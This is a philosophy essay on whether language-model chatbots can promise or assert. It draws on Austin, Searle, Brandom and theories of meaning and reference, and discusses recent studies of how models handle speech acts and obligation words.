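# Semantic competence, social participation and the capacity for commitment in language models

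## Speech acts, commitments and how a language model works

People use language to describe the world, and also to promise, order, apologise and bet. Philosophers call these speech acts, meaning things a speaker does in saying something. Chatbots, which are conversation programs built on large language models, now produce the words used in all of these acts, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone performs the acts when they do. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot not to let her forget a phone call and gets the reply "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine." The meaning of the sentence is clear, but it is harder to say what act, if any, has been performed, and harder still to say who owes her something if no reminder comes.

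### The saying, the act and the effect

The usual vocabulary for speech acts comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) collects lectures he gave at Harvard. Austin's starting point was that many sentences look like statements but serve another purpose. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence" in the right circumstances is making a bet, not reporting one.

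Austin separated three layers in any such utterance. The locutionary act is the act of saying something, which means producing words with a sense and a reference. In the reminder, "tomorrow" refers to a day, "you" to the woman, and "I" to whoever or whatever is speaking, which is harder to identify than it may seem. Making the right noises is not enough. On Austin's account, a monkey that happens to make a sound like "go" has not uttered a word, and a person who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing its meaning has uttered words but not used them to say anything.

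The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying the words. Austin noticed that "I shall" can make a promise, announce an intention or forecast the speaker's own behaviour. If a friend says "I shall be there", one can ask whether that is a promise. She can answer that it is, that she does intend to come, or that, knowing her own weaknesses, she will probably turn up. "I'll remind you" can also be any of the three, and the meaning of the words does not determine which. Phrases like "I promise" exist largely to make clear which act the speaker is performing.

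The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying the words. In this case, the woman stops worrying and doesn't set an alarm. Austin put the speaker's being bound by a promise on the illocutionary side and counted only further consequences, such as her reliance, as perlocutionary. That seems right, since people can rely on something without a promise, as they do on weather forecasts or a neighbour who always mows at nine. Austin did think that a promise normally requires the hearer to hear it and take it as a promise, an effect he called uptake, and the woman does both.

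Speech acts can go wrong in different ways, and the differences matter for the chatbot. The conditions that must hold for a speech act to go right are called felicity conditions, and Austin listed six: (1) there must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect; (2) the people and circumstances must suit it; the participants must carry it out (3) correctly and (4) completely; (5) they must have the thoughts and intentions it calls for; and (6) they must afterwards behave accordingly. A breach of any of the first four is a misfire, which means the act is not performed. For example, if a purser conducts a wedding in the captain's place, the couple is not married. Austin called a breach of either of the last two an abuse. The act is still performed in that case, as when someone makes a promise he does not intend to keep.

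People tend to confuse two complaints about the reminder. "It doesn't really mean it" alleges what Austin called an abuse, and an insincere promise still binds, whereas "It isn't the sort of thing that can promise" alleges a misfire, which would mean the chatbot has promised nothing. Austin rejected the idea that a promise is the outward sign of an inward spiritual act, because it would give everyone who breaks a promise an excuse. He preferred the saying "our word is our bond". But his scheme doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a suitable person for the procedure of promising. His borderline case was a saint who baptised penguins, and he left open whether there is no procedure for baptising penguins or whether the procedure exists but doesn't apply to them. Much depends on what other people accept. This is why Searle later grouped judges and banknotes under "status functions", which a thing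 has only because people collectively recognise it.

### Searle's conditions for a promise

In *What is a Speech Act?*, Austin's student John Searle (1965) gave nine conditions for a speaker to promise sincerely and without defect, each necessary and together sufficient. He considered only explicit promises, so the fairest wording for the reply is "I promise to remind you tomorrow at nine."

1. Speaker and hearer can communicate normally. They know the language, they are conscious of what they are doing, nobody is threatening the speaker, and they are not joking or acting in a play.
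2. The speaker expresses a content, here that the speaker will remind the woman at nine.
3. That content concerns a future act of the speaker's own. One cannot promise that somebody else will do something, though one can promise to see that they do. If a separate program sends the reminder, this condition already needs some care.
4. The hearer would prefer the act done, and the speaker believes so. This separates promises from threats. A teacher who says "I promise I'll fail you" is giving a warning, in strong words.
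5. It is not obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway. Searle's example is a happily married man who promises his wife not to desert her next week and leaves her more anxious than before.
6. The speaker intends to do it.
7. The speaker intends the utterance to put him or her under an obligation to do it. Searle called this the essential condition.
8. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise these two intentions, and to do so through the conventional meaning of the sentence.
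9. The sentence is one that the rules of the language set aside for this purpose. Together with the previous condition this excludes a case Searle invented, a captured American soldier who recites a line of German poetry so that his Italian captors will take him for a German officer. He wants them to believe it, but the words don't mean it.

Insincere promises are still promises, so Searle then weakened the sixth condition, which had required the speaker to intend to do the act. The speaker now only has to intend the utterance to make him or her *responsible* for intending to do it. This is why "I promise to do it but I don't intend to" sounds absurd.

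The conditions that concern the woman are easily met, as is the one that concerns the chatbot's English. The conditions that require consciousness and intention are harder to meet. Weakening the conditions to allow for insincere promises does not help, because it replaces one intention with another and leaves the essential condition unchanged. For Searle, a speaker with no intentions therefore cannot promise even in bad faith, whereas Austin's list puts a missing intention among the abuses. Whether a language model has intentions is controversial. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes positions that range from treating talk of such intentions as a category mistake to taking it literally.

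Searle also offered an answer to an old puzzle about how words alone can create an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes a passage in which Hume finds this about as mysterious as transubstantiation. Searle replied that one might as well ask how a touchdown can create six points. Some rules regulate conduct that would exist without them, as table manners regulate eating. Constitutive rules create the activity itself, and often take the form "X counts as Y". Saying "I promise" counts as undertaking an obligation when the other conditions hold.

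This is a good account of what a promise is, but it is less clear that it explains why anyone should keep one. A person can know the rules of football without having any obligation to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, between conventions that make promises possible and conventions that give them their moral force. One can accept that conventions make promises possible and still think that their moral force comes from something else.

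### What promises and assertions demand afterwards

Suppose the reply had been "I've set a reminder for nine." This describes a past action, so it cannot be a promise. It looks like an assertion, a claim that something is the case, and assertions also commit the speaker.

Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, identifies two parts of this commitment. The first is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. Marsili takes this idea from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who compared asserting to signing a contract. The second is a responsibility to answer legitimate challenges. If asked "Is that true?", the speaker should give reasons, point to someone whose word they are relying on, or retract the claim. Someone who says "I guess the reminder is set" can dismiss the question, unlike someone who says flatly that it is set.

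Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, points out that retracting a claim on Wednesday does not make it false that the speaker made it on Monday. The retraction must end something else, and the natural candidate is the speaker's commitment, which began with the assertion. Ball describes commitment in general as an obligation to ensure something. A promiser ensures it by acting, while an asserter, in his view, ensures it by knowing that the claim is true.

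Ball disagrees with those who think an asserter owes further evidence whenever someone asks. A birdwatcher who sees a goldfinch in the yard may have no evidence to offer beyond the fact that she sees it, but she is still entitled to say it is there. Entitlement here means having adequate grounds or authority for a claim or act. The example shows that demands for evidence must stop somewhere, but not that a speaker may ignore a fair challenge. It is still serviceable to describe an asserter as someone who must defend the claim or withdraw it.

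A speaker can withdraw a claim on their own but needs the other person's permission to get out of a promise, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrate. Whether chatbots assert anything in the full sense is also disputed. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take the objections seriously enough to propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion".

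### Three senses of "commitment"

The word "commitment" causes a lot of confusion in discussions of AI, because people use it for at least three things.

The first is owing. If the woman has received a promise, some party owes her a reminder. Obligations of this kind are voluntary and are owed to a particular person rather than to everyone. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the person who receives a promise as having temporary authority over what the other does in that one matter. The woman may insist on the reminder or waive the promise, but her boss may not join the conversation and waive it for her. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of AI agents in workplace chat, makes it a rule that releasing a promise depends on having the standing to do so, not on rank.

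Commitment can also mean persisting in an intention, as when people call a runner committed to her training. Research on artificial agents often uses the word this way, as in the often-cited paper "Intention is choice with commitment". A system that keeps the goal of sending the reminder through fifty other tasks is committed in this sense. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, allowed that decisions resemble promises up to a point, since both close off options and give a person reason to act. But promises are commitments *to others*, while someone who has only decided to do something can change her mind without asking anybody.

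Finally, people speak of committing themselves when they make backing out impossible or attach a penalty to it, for instance by giving a friend the car keys before a party. Hobbes thought that promises needed this kind of support because words were too weak to bind people without a power that could punish them. His view concerns why people do what they promised, which is separate from whether they owe it. A person who promised to call at nine still owes the call after forgetting to make it, whereas an alarm clock set for nine will ring on time without owing anyone anything.

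The woman's question is about commitment in the sense of owing something, so from here on "commitment" means being normatively bound to do something or to stand by a claim. A system's persistence and any mechanism that forces an outcome affect whether the reminder arrives, but neither makes anyone owe it to her.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next one:

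P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

After "To be or not to", the model should give the token "be" the highest probability. The software writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and running the model again.

Millière and Buckner divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts text well across a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of different replies, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both stages probably contribute to a sentence like "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine", because human writing is full of such offers and the people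 who rank replies like an obliging tone.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a conversation doesn't change the model itself. The model's input is the text in its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can process at one time. When a product offers "memory", other software usually saves notes and puts them back into the context window later. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a call to a calendar, and software outside the model executes the request and returns the result as more text. The runtime is the software around the model that controls when it runs, which saved notes it receives and which tools it can call.

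For the woman to get her reminder, the output has to contain a call to a scheduling tool as well as the friendly sentence. The runtime has to keep the entry overnight and, at nine, either send the notification itself or start the model again with the saved note in its context. The model need not be running for her between the reply and nine o'clock. Because the sentence and the tool call are separate pieces of output, the model can produce the sentence without the call. Sometimes no suitable tool exists. *Empty Commitments* (Ololade, Galvis and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or runtime can carry out.

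### Skill with meaning and being a party

Semantic competence is the ability to use and interpret expressions according to their meaning. Social-world participation is being a party whose words and acts change what it owes others and what they owe it. The chatbot's reply is evidence about its semantic competence. Whether anyone now owes the woman something because of that reply, and whether the chatbot could be the one who owes it, depends on social-world participation.

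The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between what a sentence means and the act a speaker performs by saying it. A man talking in his sleep says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower." The sentence is meaningful, but he has promised nothing. This counts against the philosopher Cohen's 1964 objection that the meaning of "I promise" already guarantees a promise, which would make Austin's illocutionary layer unnecessary. People can also perform such acts without words, as when Austin's gambler makes a bet by putting a coin into a betting machine.

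The sleep-talker's case shows that a meaningful sentence can fail to bind anyone on one occasion. But he makes promises when he is awake, and people hold him to them, so his case does not show that something that had never been answerable to anybody could mean anything by its words.

Robert Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which speakers track each other's commitments and entitlements, and he takes the meaning of what people say to depend on this practice. For anyone who accepts this view, whether a chatbot has full command of the word "promise" cannot be separated from whether it takes part in the practice of owing. Millière and Buckner record a related worry about the idea that a model learns meanings by learning how words connect with one another: the statistics of text might imitate the inferential roles of words without their normative force. They also warn against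 inferring that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. The training method alone therefore doesn't settle the matter for either side.

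## What language models can do with meaning

Most chatbot users assume that "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine" means what it would mean coming from a friend, but some philosophers deny this. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether the chatbot has promised anything, because it has not performed what Austin called a locutionary act, the use of words with a sense and a reference. Language-processing researchers are divided too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the participants agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

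Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views using the distinction between inferential and referential meaning. Inferential meaning concerns how expressions relate to each other, as when "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is an animal". Referential meaning concerns how expressions relate to things, as when "Rex" picks out a particular dog. He finds five views in the literature and adds one of his own.

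| View | Inferential meaning | Reference | What secures the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax only | No | No | |
| Inference only | Yes | No | |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes | A structure inside the model that mirrors relations among things |
| Community | Yes | Yes | A history of use that links words to things |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only in chatbots | Feedback from people in conversation |
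| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Internal maps and histories of use |

### Text alone, and the roles of words

The best-known defence of the syntax-only view is *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, until it can stand in for one of the islanders in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "sticks" with the objects it refers to.

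The story has proved a poor prediction, since chatbots now answer unfamiliar practical questions of this kind quite well. Søgaard's explanation is that a model is too small to memorise more than a fraction of its training text, so it has to guess the rest, and guessing the next word of a physics textbook takes some grasp of how the concepts are related. He suspects that most people who say "all syntax" would, if pressed, grant models inferential meaning under another name. But Bender and Koller could accept all of this about performance and still hold that a system that has had no contact with sticks doesn't refer to them, even when it gives good advice on using them.

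Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference matters less than this argument assumes. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, has a meaning but refers to nothing. They hold a version of conceptual role semantics, on which a word's meaning lies largely in its connections with other words, and text contains plenty of evidence about those connections. "Promise" fits this account fairly well. To understand promises, one mostly needs to know how they relate to keeping, breaking, releasing and owing, and a model can learn that by reading.

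Their evidence is that words whose internal vectors lie close together in a network tend to be words that people judge similar. That falls short of conceptual role semantics, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, wanted roles to extend from perception to action, and Millière and Buckner observe that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. This objection is somewhat weaker for a chatbot that can act, for example by writing to a calendar. Holism remains a worry, because if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, a small round of retraining might change the meaning of every word the model uses.

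### Borrowed reference

People can refer to things they have never encountered. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's 2024 paper, someone reads a single sentence stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats it. Gödel proved that, so the speaker has said something false about Peano, despite knowing nothing else about him. According to the externalist theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the name refers to Peano through a chain of uses that goes back to when he was given it. Putnam's example was Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water" and may have exactly the same thoughts in their heads as people here, yet their word refers to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text consists of words with such histories of use, and that this may be enough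 for the model's own words to refer.

Kripke required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that they have no clear argument that models can have such intentions, but they see none that models can't, and they think a very light intention to go along with the community would be enough. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder answers. Koch holds that a model's design, which makes it reproduce existing patterns of use, plays the role that the intention plays in people. Pepp drops the requirement altogether, arguing that people sometimes refer involuntarily and that reference can be passed on by mechanical repetition.

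Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises a different difficulty, which is to explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of H2O that anyone called "water" also contained oxygen, so the history of contact doesn't determine which one the word refers to. Appealing to chemists doesn't help much, since what they count as water varies with the experiment, and specifying which of their uses matter brings back the beliefs and discriminations that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to do without. Ostertag concludes that their quick route fails, but he doesn't conclude that models cannot refer. His problem, however, is about how the word first got its reference, which people settled long before models existed. The aardvark case is harder for a model because it concerns what a speaker has to do to borrow a word's reference from others.

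Søgaard objects that the community view is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same causal connection to human writing as a good model. He also rejects the chatbots-only view, which Butlin, and Mollo and Millière, defend. Suppose developers put a model through conversational training and none of its weights change, because it was already good enough. The models before and after training are identical, yet on this view only the second refers to anything. Søgaard finds that absurd. It is odd, but externalists already accept in the Twin Earth case that two speakers who are alike inside can mean different things because of their histories, so they have little reason to be troubled by this result.

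Søgaard's own view combines internal maps with historical chains of use. The evidence for maps is that models trained on different languages have vector geometries similar enough for researchers to align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without supplying any translations. Researchers can also align language models with image models in a similar way. Søgaard calls the resulting reference "weak" because it links words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. He suggests that colour words get their reference mainly from such maps and proper names mainly from chains of use. This division is sensible, but two aligned maps are about something only if one of them already is. An image model's map arguably is, because it is based on photographs.

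### Meaning as in a library

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries, which contain meaning but have no intentions. A copy of a text has derivative meaning, which depends on the basic meaning of the author's original. Language models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can still have derivative meaning, because the model takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on that text having been intelligible.

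*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) similarly concludes that models get around the problem of connecting symbols to the world by using content that people have already connected. It defines an answer as sound when every proposition a reader draws from it is one that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. Because the reader turns the output into propositions in this formal scheme, the scheme assumes that the reader supplies the meaning and cannot be used to prove that claim.

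Lederman and Mahowald raise the main difficulty for bibliotechnism themselves. Models seem able to name new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier text used the name for that thing, so the name can't inherit its reference from earlier text. Their solution is that a model has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. This goes some way beyond treating the model as a library. The "I" in "I'll remind you" poses a related problem. Human writing can supply the rule that "I" stands for whoever is speaking, but not a speaker for the model's "I" to refer to. Søgaard regards it as an open empirical question whether a model can learn the special status of such words from text statistics.

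### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on an occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, which language models lack. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she has seen the animal, when everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. What she said seems false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret it in a way that makes it true. On this argument, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, regardless of how they interpreted it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point from ambiguous words to all language, since any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages and something has to determine which one is in use.

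The intentions they require are modest. Sita need not be able to state them. She only needs to have two separate concepts, one for the animal and one for the equipment, and one of them must explain why she spoke. They argue, partly on engineering grounds, that models lack even this. The software turns "bat" into the same numerical code whichever meaning applies, and the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans without any sign of which it is handling.

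The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that each token starts with a generic vector, which the network then repeatedly adjusts according to the surrounding words, so the internal state for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the vectors would remain open to many interpretations however finely they differed. But the same could be said of patterns of firing neurons, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Sita's inner states represent bats because those states correspond systematically to bats and guide what she says. To find out whether a model has such states, we have to examine the model.

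They also reject the idea that a model's words have derivative meaning. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* keeps the book's meaning, they argue, because the copier doesn't change the text, whereas a model does. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar and word statistics of English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model was never sensitive to meaning. This proves less than it seems to. Speakers on Twin Earth are also internally identical to speakers on Earth, yet externalists hold that some of their words differ in meaning. An externalist can likewise reply that the second model's words have the second community's meanings.

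Language models' outputs could seem meaningful even if they are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them with a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. People read both as if a competent speaker had written them, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". They accept that people can gain knowledge by reading chatbots' outputs in this way. The comparison understates how much there is to explain, because language models can also answer follow-up questions, which an ant's trail cannot do.

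### Looking inside a model

*Agentic Large Language Models* also reports Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle such questions by studying models' internal representations, not by thought experiments alone. Millière and Buckner describe how such a study works. For example, researchers could test whether a model represents the subject as plural in the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular.

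1. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read "singular" or "plural" off the model's internal activity, and test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the model may be making no use of it.
2. They then remove or alter that information and leave the rest alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was using the information. Experiments by Lasri and colleagues in 2022 had this result.
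3. They look at mistakes. When the model wrongly produces "is", the probe should read "singular", and correcting the internal state should correct the verb.

The last step matters because a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a frog's neurons respond to flies and sometimes to bees, one could say that the frog mistakes bees for flies, or that it correctly detects "fly or bee". Philosophers usually decide by asking what evolution selected the response for. For a language model, the equivalent question is what training selected for. Training a model to predict the next word clearly selects for tracking grammar, but less clearly for tracking the world. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training does select for tracking the world, because it rewards factual accuracy.

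Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Researchers could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed the state of a square in that activity, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The model had evidently built something like a map of a board it had never seen. Later work suggests that this map is a patchwork of local and sometimes conflicting rules, and nobody has found the model using it to plan ahead. Researchers still dispute whether models trained on ordinary text build similar maps of the real world. Probes, the tools used to read a model's internal activity, can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes designed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on negations of the same statements.

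One could run these tests on the reminder. If changing a single internal state changed "nine in the morning" to "nine in the evening" in both the conversation and the calendar entry, it would be hard to maintain that nothing determined which time was meant. One could learn from the experiment what the reminder was about, but not whether anyone was obliged to give it.

### Judging what a speaker may say

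"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed this out in 1942, and the usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity comes from asserting the sentence, so it disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether models take the speech act into account. They asked eleven open-weight models of roughly 4 to 36 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, to judge whether a speaker, Robin, was making sense. Robin made 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and continued each with "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Overall, the models placed Moore's sentence between the coherent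 one and the contradiction, as people do, and rewording it generally made no difference. When Robin instead read the claim from a school worksheet before adding her comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and by 40 if they did not. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by 6 and 15 points, so the classroom setting alone doesn't explain the change.

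This is real skill with speech acts. To find out where it comes from, the researchers compared it with a standard model of how listeners reason about speakers:

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

S is the probability that a speaker in situation s chooses the utterance u. A is 1 if the norms of the speaker's act permit u in that situation and 0 otherwise. N is the number of situations in which u is true, and including it favours informative utterances. L is the probability that a listener assigns to the situation after hearing u, starting from a prior probability P. If a speaker would never say u in some situation, S is zero, so L must be zero too.

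The models' answers did not fit together in this way. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she would say, most of the models ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it" and predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. When asked what might explain that sentence, they accepted this same situation. With reasoning switched on, the models as listeners accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. The researchers also examined 1,741 reasoning traces, the working that models write out before answering. Where Moore's sentence came without context, the model cited a rule about the paradox or about sincere assertion in 70 per cent of the traces and then rejected the sentence. In none of them did it work from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she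 could assert.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". That fits the results, but the traces may not reflect how the models reach their answers, and larger models may do better. The researchers also did not give people the speaker-and-listener test, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. The models were always judging somebody else, so the results don't settle whether the models' own outputs are assertions.

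### "Must", "should" and "have to"

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counts how many times per 10,000 words people and models use seven expressions of obligation, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to". Its main comparisons involve ChatGPT and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

| Kind of text | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narratives based on news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
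| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.7 on stories it wrote from the same fiction prompts. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgements, people used these expressions about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times.

In the news narratives and the answers to questions, people wrote "have to" three times as often as the models (5.3 against 1.7) and "should" somewhat more often, while the models used "must" and "need to" slightly more. In one pair of stories about a mother alarmed by her daughter's behaviour, a character in the human's version cries that she *has to*, for her own safety, while one in GPT-4o's version remarks that they really *need to* talk. Hart and colleagues think that models have picked up the style of edited prose and instructions,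 where obligation sounds procedural, and that post-training may also play a part.

These counts include some words that don't express obligations. The list of obligation words from the human story, for example, includes "must be a witch", which expresses a guess. People used more of these expressions than GPT-4o on average, but in only 55 per cent of the paired stories. More importantly for the reminder, the study did not count "I will" or "I promise", which speakers use to take on obligations.

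If a later model closed both gaps, working out every judgement about Robin from her situation and writing "have to" exactly as often as people do, it would have an excellent grasp of what a promise requires of the person who makes it. An interpreter at a business meeting has this grasp too, but when she says "We promise delivery by Friday", her client owes the delivery. Conversely, a tourist who agrees to a price in a language she barely speaks owes the money. Skill with the words helps a speaker know what she is undertaking, but it doesn't determine who has undertaken it. Brandom's followers would add that the interpreter acquired her skill among people who held her to what she said, and they doubt that anything could have that skill without such a history.

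## Whether meaning something requires being answerable for it

Brandom holds that the content of a sentence consists in the commitments that speakers take on and attribute to each other when they use it. If he is right, a system that never takes on a commitment cannot fully grasp that content, and semantic competence is not distinct from participation in the social world.

The claim that meaning something requires being answerable for it could mean two things. It could mean that words have meaning only because there is a community whose members answer for what they say. A chatbot could satisfy that condition without being answerable for anything, because it takes its words from such a community. Or it could mean that every speaker must be personally answerable in order to mean something. Only the second, stronger claim threatens the distinction, and it needs a separate argument.

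### Scorekeeping and a late parcel

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains what sentences mean by what people do with them. On his account, when somebody makes a claim, each listener updates a running score for everyone in the conversation.

1. Add the claim to the speaker's commitments, with whatever follows from it. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, gives the example of someone who says "There is a tiger" and is thereby also committed to there being a mammal.
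2. Check for incompatible claims. An apple can't be red all over and green all over, so a speaker who is committed to one of these loses any entitlement to the other.
3. Decide whether the speaker is entitled to the claim. The answer is yes by default, unless there is some reason for doubt.
4. If the speaker is entitled to it, let others repeat it on the speaker's authority. When somebody challenges them, they can refer the challenge back to the original speaker.

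Brandom holds that the content of a claim consists of what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle a speaker to it and what it rules out.

Suppose Ruth is waiting for a parcel and Omar, a clerk at the depot, tells her it left on Monday. She objects that the tracking page showed it still there on Tuesday. He replies that the driver signed for it on Monday and that the page runs a day late. Then he looks at the signature again, sees that it is for somebody else's parcel, and takes back his claim.

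| After | Omar's commitments | Omar's entitlements | Ruth's commitments | Ruth's entitlements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim | The parcel left on Monday, so it was not there on Tuesday | To both, by default | None yet | May repeat the claim on Omar's word |
| The challenge | Unchanged | In doubt until he answers | The page put the parcel at the depot on Tuesday, and it was there | To both, because of the page; Omar's word is no longer enough |
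| The reason | The same, plus the signature and the page's delay | Restored | Unchanged | Only to what the page showed; may repeat Omar's claim again |
| The retraction | The page's delay, and that the signature is for another parcel | To both of these | Unchanged | Only to what the page showed; may not repeat Omar's claim |

After Omar gives his reason, Ruth is still committed to the claim that the parcel was at the depot on Tuesday, because she hasn't withdrawn it, but she has lost her grounds for it. Omar's retraction doesn't restore them, since the page still runs a day late. Neither of them is now entitled to say where the parcel was on Monday night. Ruth also took a risk by objecting. She challenged Omar in the way Brandom describes, by making a claim incompatible with his, and he could ask her to defend it in turn.

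The table gives the score a fair-minded bystander might keep, but Ruth's could differ. If she knew that drivers at this depot often sign for parcels the night before they take them, she would not restore Omar's entitlement after hearing about the signature. Brandom thinks there are only the scores people keep and the reasons they can give for them, with no official score to settle such differences.

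Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right and doubts whether Brandom's commitments are normative at all. Ruth's position after the third turn gives this some support. Someone who is obliged to do something is normally permitted to do it, yet Ruth is committed to a claim that she isn't entitled to make. If Omar is committed to the parcel's absence on Tuesday only in the sense that it follows from what he said, a system could grasp such connections perfectly well without owing anybody anything. Brandom would presumably answer that Omar's commitment partly consists in his duty to respond to Ruth. That is plausible for Omar, but anyone who thinks a speaker can mean something without being answerable for it will deny that it holds in general.

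### A chatbot at the counter

Suppose the depot's chatbot produces the same sentences in Omar's place. Nobody disputes Ruth's commitments. The relations between the claims are also undisputed, since a parcel that left the depot on Monday and did not return was not there on Tuesday, whoever says so. The dispute is about the two columns that were Omar's and the entries that let Ruth repeat a claim on somebody's word.

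Settling what the chatbot's words refer to would not fill in those columns. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce a false statement. The chatbot could pick out the right parcel and be wrong about Monday, and Ruth would then want to know who has to answer for the mistake.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, would attribute no commitments to chatbots. By his account, the paper he comments on argues that chatbots do not understand language because they take no part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and that their outputs are simulations of assertions. Sambrotta calls these outputs "degenerate speech acts". They look like assertions, but there is no agent who could take on the commitment, so in Austin's vocabulary they would be misfires.

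Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, would put the model in Omar's place. They read a model that outputs "P is true" as expressing its own commitment to P within the conversation. Schlangen would instead put the company that runs the depot in Omar's place. He holds that an organisation that deploys such a system must take responsibility for the system's "commitments", because the system can't suffer the consequences of being wrong.

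These proposals disagree about who owes Ruth a defence of the claim, but they don't all disagree about whether she can learn something from it. If the columns are blank, she can still rely on the chatbot as she relies on the tracking page, provided the chatbot is usually right. But if someone challenges the claim, she can't refer them to the chatbot and consider her own part done.

### Following a rule and matching a pattern

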